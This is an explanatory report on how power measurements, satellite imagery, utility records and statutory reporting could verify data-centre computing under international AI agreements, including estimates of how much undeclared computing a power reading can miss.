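# Verifying data-centre power use under agreements on AI computing

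## What a power measurement is asked to prove

An agreement to limit AI development needs a way to check what happens inside large data centres, and one option is to measure the electricity they use. The operator is the company or state body that runs the data centre. The verifier, which could be a national regulator, a rival government or an international agency, must check that the operator follows the rules without relying on its word. Researchers in this field plan for operators that may not comply. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed proposal for monitoring AI computing, Shavit (2023) assumed an operator that might gain from breaking a rule but would break it only if it could still appear compliant.

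Electricity use is attractive evidence because every operation on a chip requires energy, and the sites in question draw as much power as heavy industry. How much a reading proves depends on where the meter is and which claim the verifier wants to test.

### From the grid to the chip

An AI data centre holds thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), along with the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes servers made up of GPUs and ordinary processors, each housed in a chassis, with roughly 8 to 12 chassis in a standard rack and many racks in a hall with controlled temperature and humidity. Transformers, backup generators, chillers, pumps and cooling towers serve the halls. Storage and networking equipment also draw power, so the servers account for only part of a site's consumption,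 as *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) notes, drawing on measurements of an entire research data centre.

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total electricity used over a period, measured in joules or watt-hours. A site that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW) uses 2,400 megawatt-hours in a day. A meter that records power repeatedly produces a power trace, and summing the trace over time gives the energy used.

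Most sites buy their electricity from the grid, though some generate part of it themselves. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power swings of AI training, follows the electricity from a 13,800-volt utility connection to an on-site substation, which lowers the voltage, and then to switchgear, which routes it around the building. It then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (battery-backed units that bridge an outage), distribution units for each floor or row, and a branch circuit to each rack. The processor runs at about one volt. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that a regulator on the server board makes the final conversion to this voltage, and that today's designs place the regulator right beside the GPU.

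Some energy turns to waste heat at every stage. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in the site's distribution lines, 2–4% in the uninterruptible supply, 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the regulators on the board. Cooling uses more power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. If a site draws 120 MW and has a PUE of 1.2, 100 MW reaches that equipment. After mid-range losses in the racks' power supplies and the boards' regulators, about 85 MW reaches the chips, not all of which are GPUs. To draw conclusions about AI computing from the 120 MW, a verifier therefore has to estimate several quantities, all of which the operator knows better.

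A meter can sit almost anywhere along this path. At the near end, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a 10-megahertz current probe around the cables feeding a GPU, in an experiment cited in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Rack meters are usually much slower. For the trials in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), the cloud company Nebius supplied rack readings at intervals of twenty seconds and one minute. Switchboards and panels sit between the rack and the street. In the cluster described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), the lowest panels feed the racks directly and are rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts. One of NVIDIA's recent Vera Rubin racks draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to Mughees and colleagues, so a panel-level meter might cover several older racks or slightly less than the full draw of one new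 rack.

The site meter is the farthest from the chips, on the supply to the whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues expect a realistic agreement to rely on rack or site meters taking around ten readings a second, roughly a million times slower than the probe on the GPU cable. A site meter measures the AI chips' power combined with that of everything else, and power supplies and batteries may have smoothed out its faster changes. But nobody has to open a server to install one.

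### Capacity, amount and kind

The usual unit of AI computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the computing used by a finished job is measured in total FLOP. NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. US Executive Order 14110 for a time required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ten thousand A100s running at peak speed would take about a year to reach that total.

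The jobs fall broadly into two types, training and inference, and the same chips can do either. Training creates or changes an AI model and can keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Meta, for example, used 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to train its Llama 3 405B model. Inference runs a finished model to produce answers, and its load varies with users' habits, by the hour and by the day of the week.

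A verifier may want to know how much computing a site could do (its capacity), how much it did over some period (the amount), or whether the work was training, inference or something unrelated to AI (the kind). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. The first violation breaks a rule on capacity, while the second breaks a rule on what happens inside a data centre and can occur at a site that every party knows about and has approved.

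A data centre can be compared to a bakery. The rating of the bakery's electrical supply limits how many ovens can run at once, but an inspector can't tell from it how busy the bakery was last month. The monthly electricity bill gives some idea of how much it baked, though a modern oven produces more loaves for the same bill than a leaky old one. Even with both the rating and the bill, the inspector wouldn't know whether the bakery makes bread or wedding cakes.

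Capacity is the claim closest to what a meter measures, but even a capacity claim needs other evidence besides the reading. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that a utility can see a continuous load of 10 MW, but that a smelter, chip factory, paper mill or large hospital has a load much like it. The size of the load alone does not show that the site does AI work. Satellite images can supply some of the context.

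For the amount, expert opinion has shifted. Wasil and colleagues thought a reasonably accurate measurement of a site's energy should convert into a reasonable approximation of its FLOP, while warning that such coarse figures might catch only large violations. That is plausible for an operator doing ordinary work in an ordinary way. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied the operator who has something to hide, and they start from a simple relation:

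power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

A power meter measures the total power a machine draws, but the operator controls both how much computing the machine does and how much energy each operation uses. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, where the data are stored and the chip's voltage. A small amount of energy-intensive computing can therefore produce the same power trace as a large amount of computing that uses less energy per operation. The hidden-compute bound is the largest amount of undeclared computing that a reading cannot rule out, expressed as a share of the machine's capacity. Without further information about the work, this bound is large.

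Total energy use does not show what kind of work a data centre is doing. The pattern of power use over time may, since large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results among chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that telling workloads apart by power would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if the verifier could temporarily inspect the operator's code. Even a perfect classifier could show only that a workload was training. Shavit points out that a model meant for social benefit and one meant for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so no meter can distinguish them by purpose.

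### Why agreements look to computing

Regulating AI through its machines is better than the alternatives, mostly because the alternatives are so easy to copy or conceal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief for policymakers, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives several physical reasons to focus on computing. Advanced models need a great deal of it, and the amount used in training roughly doubled every six months over a decade. The hardware fills large buildings and comes in countable units. Chip production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

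*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers what an agreement could track besides computing. Data and algorithms are hard to track because they take up hardly any space. Electricity leaves a large physical trace, but it has so many uses that accounting for all of it would mean inspecting everything else that runs on it. The paper concludes that an agreement should account for the computing done by AI chips, which would intrude on fewer people. Power measurements would then be supporting evidence about that computing. A limit on megawatts would be a different and blunter kind of agreement.

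The approach assumes that the most dangerous models come from large-scale training on specialised chips. Shavit conceded that his scheme was useful only as long as this held, which he called a matter of ongoing disagreement. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips multiply and algorithms improve, and they doubt that verification could hold back any given capability indefinitely. It might instead be used to monitor the most advanced systems while others prepare defences.

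### From chip logs to power meters

Shavit based his scheme on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check which a country is doing. In Shavit's scheme, software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors could test snapshots from a sample of chips against it. Governments would track the chip supply so that nobody could amass an undeclared stock.

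The chip is the weak point, because an inspector who reads a log from the operator's hardware has to trust that the hardware recorded it accurately. Shavit observed that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the security features his plan needed. In 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the tamper-resistant circuits and trustworthy monitoring software such logs require did not yet exist.

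An off-chip sensor avoids that problem. It is physically separate from the chips and the operator's software, such as a meter on a power cable or a microphone or thermal camera beside the rack. An inspector could fit one to an existing data centre without replacing any chips. Even the cooperative engineers in the Nebius trials used rack meters to help validate the power figures from NVIDIA's own software. But the UN brief, which includes tamper-detecting power meters among its options, notes that they cannot verify any internal detail of a computation. Baker and colleagues expect features built into the chips to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, if anyone can make them secure.

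Power metering gradually gained prominence in the verification literature. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed energy monitoring among ten verification methods and classed it as a national technical means, one that a state can use without the other side's permission. The same year, Scher and Thiergart treated finding the chips and ruling out a large training run as separate goals, and stressed that physical inspection could often substitute for technology that did not yet exist. In 2025, Baker and colleagues made off-chip sensors one of six verification layers. In their design, the operator declares what its machines ran, trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work to check that the results match, and power readings help show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. They also warned that an operator could probably get around the sensor layer until much more research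 was done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with contributors from some twenty institutions, appeared the same month as Baker and colleagues' paper.

Verification became urgent in 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from staff at AI laboratories and on the argument behind it, that no company can credibly slow down alone and someone must be able to confirm its rivals have slowed too. In September, according to Axios, the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on advanced AI. Engineers had already begun building verification tools. The hardware firm Amodo, which has a commercial interest in verification, lists power analysis among its projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

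### What makes a reading trustworthy

Both 2026 papers by Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that the operator cannot corrupt. This assumption is reasonable for isolating the physics, but in practice the meter would be attached to a cable in the operator's own building, possibly for years, and its data would go to people who may have a stake in the result. How much a reading can prove therefore depends on three conditions: access, chain of custody and institutional role. Access covers how close to the chips the operator must let the verifier measure, how often, and what declarations and inspections must accompany the readings. Chain of custody is documented, unbroken control of the meter and its data from manufacture to final analysis. Institutional role covers whom the measurers answer to, what they have the authority to demand, and whether the other parties have reason to accept their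 findings.

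## Estimating a site's power without entering it

A verifier that cannot enter a data centre can still observe it from above and seek records held by utilities, grid operators and regulators. Both sources reveal more about the site's capacity than about the amount or kind of computing it did.

### Satellite and thermal images

Satellite imagery is the most familiar of the national technical means. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses it to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities, as Wasil and colleagues note. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute assesses named AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators alongside it, and a substation nearby. In the United States, the substation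 usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China, it is often inside a rectangular building and can be identified only by the cables coming out.

Satellite images of a site are available to anyone. The European Sentinel-2 satellite provides free images in which each pixel covers ten metres, which is enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Identifying generators and cooling plant requires pixels of about 50 centimetres, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimetres or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The interval between usable images ranges from days to months. The company selling the images has no obvious stake in the result, and the method doesn't rely on figures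 that the site's operator could misstate, although the operator does control what the images can show.

Images can correct an operator's own account of its site. In April 2025 the data-centre builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken eighteen days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If Khazna used the term in its ordinary sense, it announced their completion about four months early.

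Satellite images are less useful once a site is finished, because the outside changes little and cars in the car park show only that staff are there. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all difficult to determine from such images. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the images can't show GPUs, but defends their use for tracking construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

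Thermal images might show whether a finished site is running. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a site drawing 100 MW has to shed about 100 MW of heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites because this heat is difficult to mask. Measuring a site's power is harder than finding the site, because a thermal image records surface temperature, and converting that into megawatts requires knowledge of the weather and the cooling system. Epoch sometimes uses thermal footage from drones to judge when a data centre has started operating, but this requires being able to fly a drone nearby.

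### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch's main method for estimating power relies on the cooling plant, because an operator has little reason to buy much more cooling than its machines need. An analyst identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units, then measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, which Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those features into the heat each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

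IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that reaches the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling plant also removes from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power capacity, whereas ordinary PUE is an average over some period of use. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

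One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW of heat. According to a permit document, the towers' water flow is 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

Epoch AI states that its estimates of a site's IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If it estimates 100 MW, there is therefore a one-in-five chance that the true value is below about 71 MW or above 140 MW. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The model is probably less accurate than this comparison suggests, because Epoch had tuned it on the same figures. Manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to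 a factor of two in either direction.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. When Epoch treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. The model does not work for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

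Combining several sources gives a better estimate than relying on one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six estimates, some based on reported power figures and others on Epoch's own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. The Colossus comparison comes from a Federation of American Scientists publication whose author had worked on Epoch's image analysis, so it isn't an independent check.

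Outside analysts also disagree with each other. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* points out that Epoch lists Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 GW of IT power, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. All these sites are in the United States, where permits are public and people in the industry talk openly. A verifier should expect larger errors in countries where neither is true.

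### Records that others hold

The utility's billing meter provides the best outside record of a site's actual electricity use. For large customers, these meters commonly log consumption at intervals of 15 minutes to an hour. The utility wants to bill for every kilowatt-hour and the customer wants to pay for no more than it used, so each has a reason to catch errors in the other's favour. This safeguard is weaker if one government controls both the utility and the data centre.

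The readings are hard to obtain because companies generally treat details of their electricity use as proprietary. A foreign verifier without an agreement would have to obtain grid data by espionage, one of the routes Wasil and colleagues consider. Utilities occasionally volunteer the figures. In May 2025, Memphis Light, Gas and Water announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW. Analysts could have guessed the second figure from satellite images, which showed a new substation about the same size as the existing one.

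Requests to connect to the grid are easier to find, but a developer submits one before building, and it states only the power the developer would like to have. In Texas, large users had requested 474 GW by late July 2026, more than five times the state's record demand, and roughly 90% of that was for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). These projects cannot all be built on the schedule requested. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reported that ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, provisionally accepted 362 projects totalling 191.8 GW for its first joint study and excluded 373 others totalling more than 300 GW. ERCOT is now asking accepted projects for evidence that they are ready to build, such as permits and a deed or lease. Connection requests can help a verifier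 find possible sites, but they are a poor guide to how much power a site will draw.

Texas also shows how little of this information becomes public. At the governor's order, ERCOT sent more than 400 projects a survey of over 250 questions, including some on ownership and self-supplied power, and required each respondent to attest that its answers were accurate. About 95% responded. ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential and then asked developers for permission to publish them. By 3 December only six projects had said they were open to publication, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

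A wider register of large loads may be coming. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that US federal regulators had approved a proposal requiring utilities to register customers of 50 MW or more. The article relies on foreign press coverage and gives few details.

Permits provide some of the missing information. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The applicant supplies these figures before installation and again if its plans change. It has some reason to request more capacity than it needs, to leave room for growth, and requesting too little puts it at legal risk. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak load, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI sites increasingly have far less.

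A permit also records only what the operator was allowed to install. In Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a flight over the site in spring 2025 showed 35. An analyst relying on the permits alone would have missed more than half of them. After public complaints, the company began dismantling the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

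### What the law makes operators report

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring energy reports. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to submit data to a European database by 15 May each year, generally covering the previous calendar year, as National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains. Operators measure and report the figures themselves. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, so the reports leave out some of the sites a rival government would most want to know about.

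Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) describes a rule that requires the European Commission and member states to keep each site's submission to the database confidential. The Commission may publish only national and EU-wide totals. But the Directive also requires member states to make sure that operators publish certain site-level data. EUDCA, the operators' trade association, says the two approaches are hard to reconcile and that the outcome depends on how each country writes the rules into national law.

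In September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that would make a little of the database's information public, subject to two months' scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. Each reporting site would receive a public label grading its PUE from A (1.15 or less) to G (above 1.9), with the first labels issued by 15 August 2027. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) reports that the label would not show the site's total electricity use, and that member states would have time to check submissions before the database issues the labels.

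An outside analyst would then know a site's PUE but not the total power to divide by it. Public grades also give operators a motive to report a low PUE. Anyone who believed an understated PUE would overestimate how much of the site's power reached its computers, and so overestimate its computing.

The United States is only now drafting a comparable survey. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, ran voluntary pilots in 2026, starting with 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area (EIA press release, 2026). In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the pilots would ask about annual electricity use, PUE and on-site generation, and that it planned to follow them with a mandatory national survey.

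On 27 November the agency proposed that survey, Form EIA-872. About 1,400 organisations would each file once a year, covering every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reported that the notice did not list the questions or state whether answering would be compulsory. The EIA would publish only aggregates, under a confidentiality law that restricts such data to statistical uses. Unless Congress changed that law, the agency could not simply pass a site's figures to a treaty inspector.

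Even an accurate yearly total has limited value to a verifier. It can reveal a site that used far more electricity than its owner admits, but it arrives months late and does not show individual training runs. Operators have little reason today to lie to a statistical agency about their consumption, but they would have one if the same number could show that they had broken an agreement.

### Power plants behind the meter

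All grid records understate the power use of data centres that generate their own electricity behind the meter, as more and more do. A utility meter measures only what a site takes from the grid. If a site uses 100 MW and its own gas turbines supply 60 MW, the utility records 40 MW. A site with no grid connection doesn't appear in the utility's records at all.

By spring 2026 the project tracker Cleanview had counted at least 46 data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, that had chosen on-site power. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, found almost 58 GW of gas-fired capacity planned or under construction in Texas, and nearly half of the plants under construction there will supply data centres without connecting to a regional grid. Meta plans to install 813 small generators at its El Paso site. These figures come second-hand from *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center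 States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*, a post by the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group. Much of the 56 GW must still be unbuilt, since the 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have a combined IT power of only 15.1 GW.

On-site plants leave other evidence. Their exhaust stacks are visible from above, they need air permits, and a gas supplier meters their fuel. A verifier can combine this evidence, though each kind has its own error. Turbines may stand idle as reserves, and estimating electricity output from a gas bill requires knowing how efficient the turbines are. The same problem can arise inside a site that a verifier monitors, if some of the supply bypasses the meter.

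### From megawatts to chips and FLOP

Suppose a verifier has established, by whatever means, that a site draws 100 MW. Getting from there to an amount of computing takes a series of assumptions. Assume that the PUE is 1.2 and that all the IT power goes to servers with NVIDIA's H100 chips. Each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of ordinary processors, networking and other equipment. Its peak speed is 0.989 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in the 16-bit format, and it achieves 40% of that during training. Finally, assume that every chip works on the same job without a break. Then:

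100 MW ÷ 1.2 = 83.3 MW of IT power

83.3 MW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 59,500 chips

59,500 × 0.989 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = about 2.35 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (2.35 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = about 4.25 million seconds, or 49 days

The site could therefore complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run in about seven weeks. The table repeats the calculation with a PUE of 1.4 and with a newer NVIDIA chip, the B200, assuming 2.1 kW per chip and a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. The last column is for 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed of both chips. Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

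| Chip | PUE | Chips at 100 MW | Days to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 16-bit | Days to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.2 | 59,500 | 49 | 25 |
| H100 | 1.4 | 51,000 | 57 | 29 |
| B200 | 1.2 | 39,700 | 29 | 15 |
| B200 | 1.4 | 34,000 | 34 | 17 |

The same 100 MW is consistent with anything from 15 to 57 days, a nearly fourfold range. PUE accounts for little of it. Chip type and number format matter much more, and neither is visible from outside. If the 100 MW is itself one of Epoch's estimates, which could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range grows to roughly 10 to 80 days. All of these figures assume that the operator is doing ordinary work efficiently and isn't concealing anything.

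When Epoch doesn't know which chips a site holds, it infers them from the site's owner and opening date. It assumes that chips enter service about three months after their sale, so a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 probably holds B200s, and a Google site that opened in early 2026 probably holds a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. It then converts the total to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. Inferring chips this way is reasonable for companies whose purchases analysts follow closely, but much weaker for a state that buys discreetly or makes its own chips.

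Newer chips also make any fixed conversion from power to computing capacity outdated. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s. Epoch projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds, while computing capacity would grow to about four and a half times its earlier level. An agreement that limited megawatts as a proxy for computing capacity would have to keep lowering the limit.

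The calculation also treats a site's capacity as its power use, and the two can differ widely. A study in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 estimated that 403 large US data centres used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, The Vanguard USA reported in *Study: 403 US Hyperscale Data Centers Used About 82 TWh*. That is an average of about 23 MW per site, while the average site was a 40 MW facility. The total ranged from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours depending on the assumed load, and it excluded on-site generation. AI training sites probably run closer to their limits than the average cloud data centre, but a verifier working from outside would have to assume this.

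### A site nobody declared

The methods described so far require a known location. Finding a site that its owner has not declared is harder, because image analysis usually starts with a tip about where to look. Epoch finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings they found to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

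Without a lead of this kind, analysts must search a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists judges satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* is more optimistic about the largest sites, because the massive chillers they need are hard to hide. These views are compatible, since a gigawatt campus is conspicuous in the right image, but analysts still have to choose which images to examine.

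Epoch estimates that its database contained 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, which gives some idea of how much an open search finds. The probability of catching a secret site could be higher or lower than this. Epoch leaves out most older sites and gives priority to large ones, so a determined search could find more than it has. But most of the sites it did find belong to companies that had announced them or filed for permits, mainly in the United States, and a government hiding a site would do neither. Epoch also acknowledges that it may have missed many data centres below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of computing.

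Statutory reporting doesn't solve this problem, even though its thresholds are low enough. A site with 1 MW of IT power, the proposed American threshold, would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP even with B200s running in 8-bit, so any site capable of a large training run is far above the threshold. But a survey reaches only the sites on its list, and an undeclared site would neither be listed nor cooperate. EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021), which reported on a pilot study of 50 data-centre buildings, concluded that publishing reliable figures would take both a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation.

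The first sign of an undeclared data centre has to come from other kinds of intelligence. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in chip imports that a country's declared data centres can't explain, or for large purchases of AI hardware in financial records. Insiders might also come forward if governments protect and reward them. Wasil and colleagues think it plausible that these methods, combined with imagery and energy monitoring, would detect large-scale AI infrastructure, though they accept that a determined state could defeat any one of them. Their case for remote detection therefore depends on some methods catching what others miss, and it is strongest for the biggest sites.

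### A large computing site without AI chips

Analysts can also find a site but misjudge what it contains. A cloud data centre full of ordinary processors has the same cooling units, generators and substation as an AI data centre of equal power. A large bitcoin mine may too, although its chips can perform only one narrow calculation and cannot train an AI model. Epoch's three visual features distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories, but they don't show which chips are inside.

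If a verifier applied the worked example to a 100 MW bitcoin mine, it would report 59,500 H100s where there were none. The calculation assumes that all the IT power goes to AI chips, so it can't reveal the mistake. Grid records show only the size of the load. The EIA's pilots did ask operators to classify their data centres and describe their servers, but those answers are self-reported.

Information about the owner usually settles what a site is used for. An analyst can be fairly confident about a building that Google put up in 2026, because Google's chip purchases and AI business are well known. A site with an obscure owner and no published customers could be used for almost anything, so an outside estimate of 100 MW is a reason to ask for a declaration or an inspection. Even at well-documented sites, Epoch sometimes cannot tell which AI company is renting the machines or how many of them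 it uses.

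## How much computing a power reading can miss

Suppose the verifier has far better access than a satellite provides, and knows which chips a machine contains, what work the operator has declared, and, from a trusted meter, how much energy the chips used in total. It still can't determine exactly how much computing they did, because the energy an operation needs depends on how the operator runs the chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, calculates the hidden-compute bound, which is the most undeclared work consistent with such an energy total. Their worst case for NVIDIA's A100 was 1.16 times the chip's capacity, so a meter alone constrains the amount of computing only weakly.

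### The energy cost of one operation

A chip draws some power whenever it is on, and more when its transistors switch. Engineers have a standard formula for the power that switching uses:

switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Activity is the share of the circuitry that switches in each clock cycle, and capacitance reflects how much electric charge the circuitry needs in order to switch. Dividing this power by the number of operations per second gives the energy per operation. A faster clock raises both in the same proportion, so clock speed cancels out:

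energy per operation = activity × capacitance per operation × voltage²

Clock speed still affects the result indirectly, because a chip generally needs a higher voltage to run faster. The operator influences all three terms by choosing the number format, data, storage location and voltage.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much an A100's energy use per operation depends on number format, data and storage location. They had it multiply square matrices with 2,048 rows, which takes about 17 billion operations whatever numbers the matrices contain, and divided the energy used by that count. Across the 60 combinations they tested, energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold difference.

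Most of that range came from the number format. With the data and storage location held fixed, 32-bit, the format that used the most energy, typically used 13.5 times as much per operation as 8-bit, which used the least. Changing the data changed the energy by a factor of 1.88. Storage location made a difference of only 4%, although it would probably matter much more for work that consists mainly of fetching data from memory. The researchers could not test voltage because they could not control the clock on the computing cluster. They assumed from published hardware figures that voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

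The power a chip uses depends on the data it processes, even when it carries out the same multiplications. A chip stores numbers as bits, and *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposed that random data use more power because more of those bits flip from one clock cycle to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on training software, describes a 2022 experiment in which Bhalachandra and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with fixed and with random values. The random values raised average power by 67% and slowed the chip by about 4%, so each operation used roughly 74% more energy.

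Timing the work would not necessarily expose the difference. The same paper describes 2024 experiments by Gregersen and colleagues in which changing the data in a matrix multiplication changed power use by up to almost 40%. In their main A100 tests, the average running time for a given number format stayed the same to the microsecond.

### The power of an idle chip

A verifier also needs to know how much power a chip draws when it isn't computing, and this varies too. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured an A100 at 53.7 watts with no program using it and 80.0 watts once a program had opened a session but was computing nothing. An H100 went from 71.8 to 121.7 watts. (The idle H100s in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* averaged 72.5 watts each, close to the 71.8 watts here.) Both increases happened because the chip's clock jumped to a high speed when the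 session opened and stayed there. Filling the chip's memory with a model changed its power draw by less than one watt.

Idle power also differs between cards of the same type. Another A100 in Vadari's tests idled at about 105 watts with a session open, compared with 80 for the first.

Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100 chip in five idle states, five times each. The lowest reading was 62.9 watts, before any program had opened a session, and the highest was 96.2 watts, just after a spell of heavy computing. Power then fell to 76.5 watts over the next four measurements. They still based their upper limit on the peak because an operator could leave a chip in that state and the meter would not show which state it was in. After allowing 5% for meter error, they put idle power between 59.8 and 101.0 watts, a range of 41.2 watts.

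That range may be too narrow for a verifier that hasn't tested the particular cards it is monitoring. Vadari's lowest and highest A100 readings both fall outside the range, although Vadari used a different version of the card.

### The energy budget and the capacity limit

Kimpson and colleagues derive the hidden-compute bound under two assumptions:

- The meter is honest, and its random noise averages out over a long enough period.
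- The declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm this, so the verifier needs some other way to check it.

The figure of 1.16 also holds only if the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. For 16-bit work on the A100, confirming the format narrows the range of energy per operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Without that check, the range would be about seventeen times as wide.

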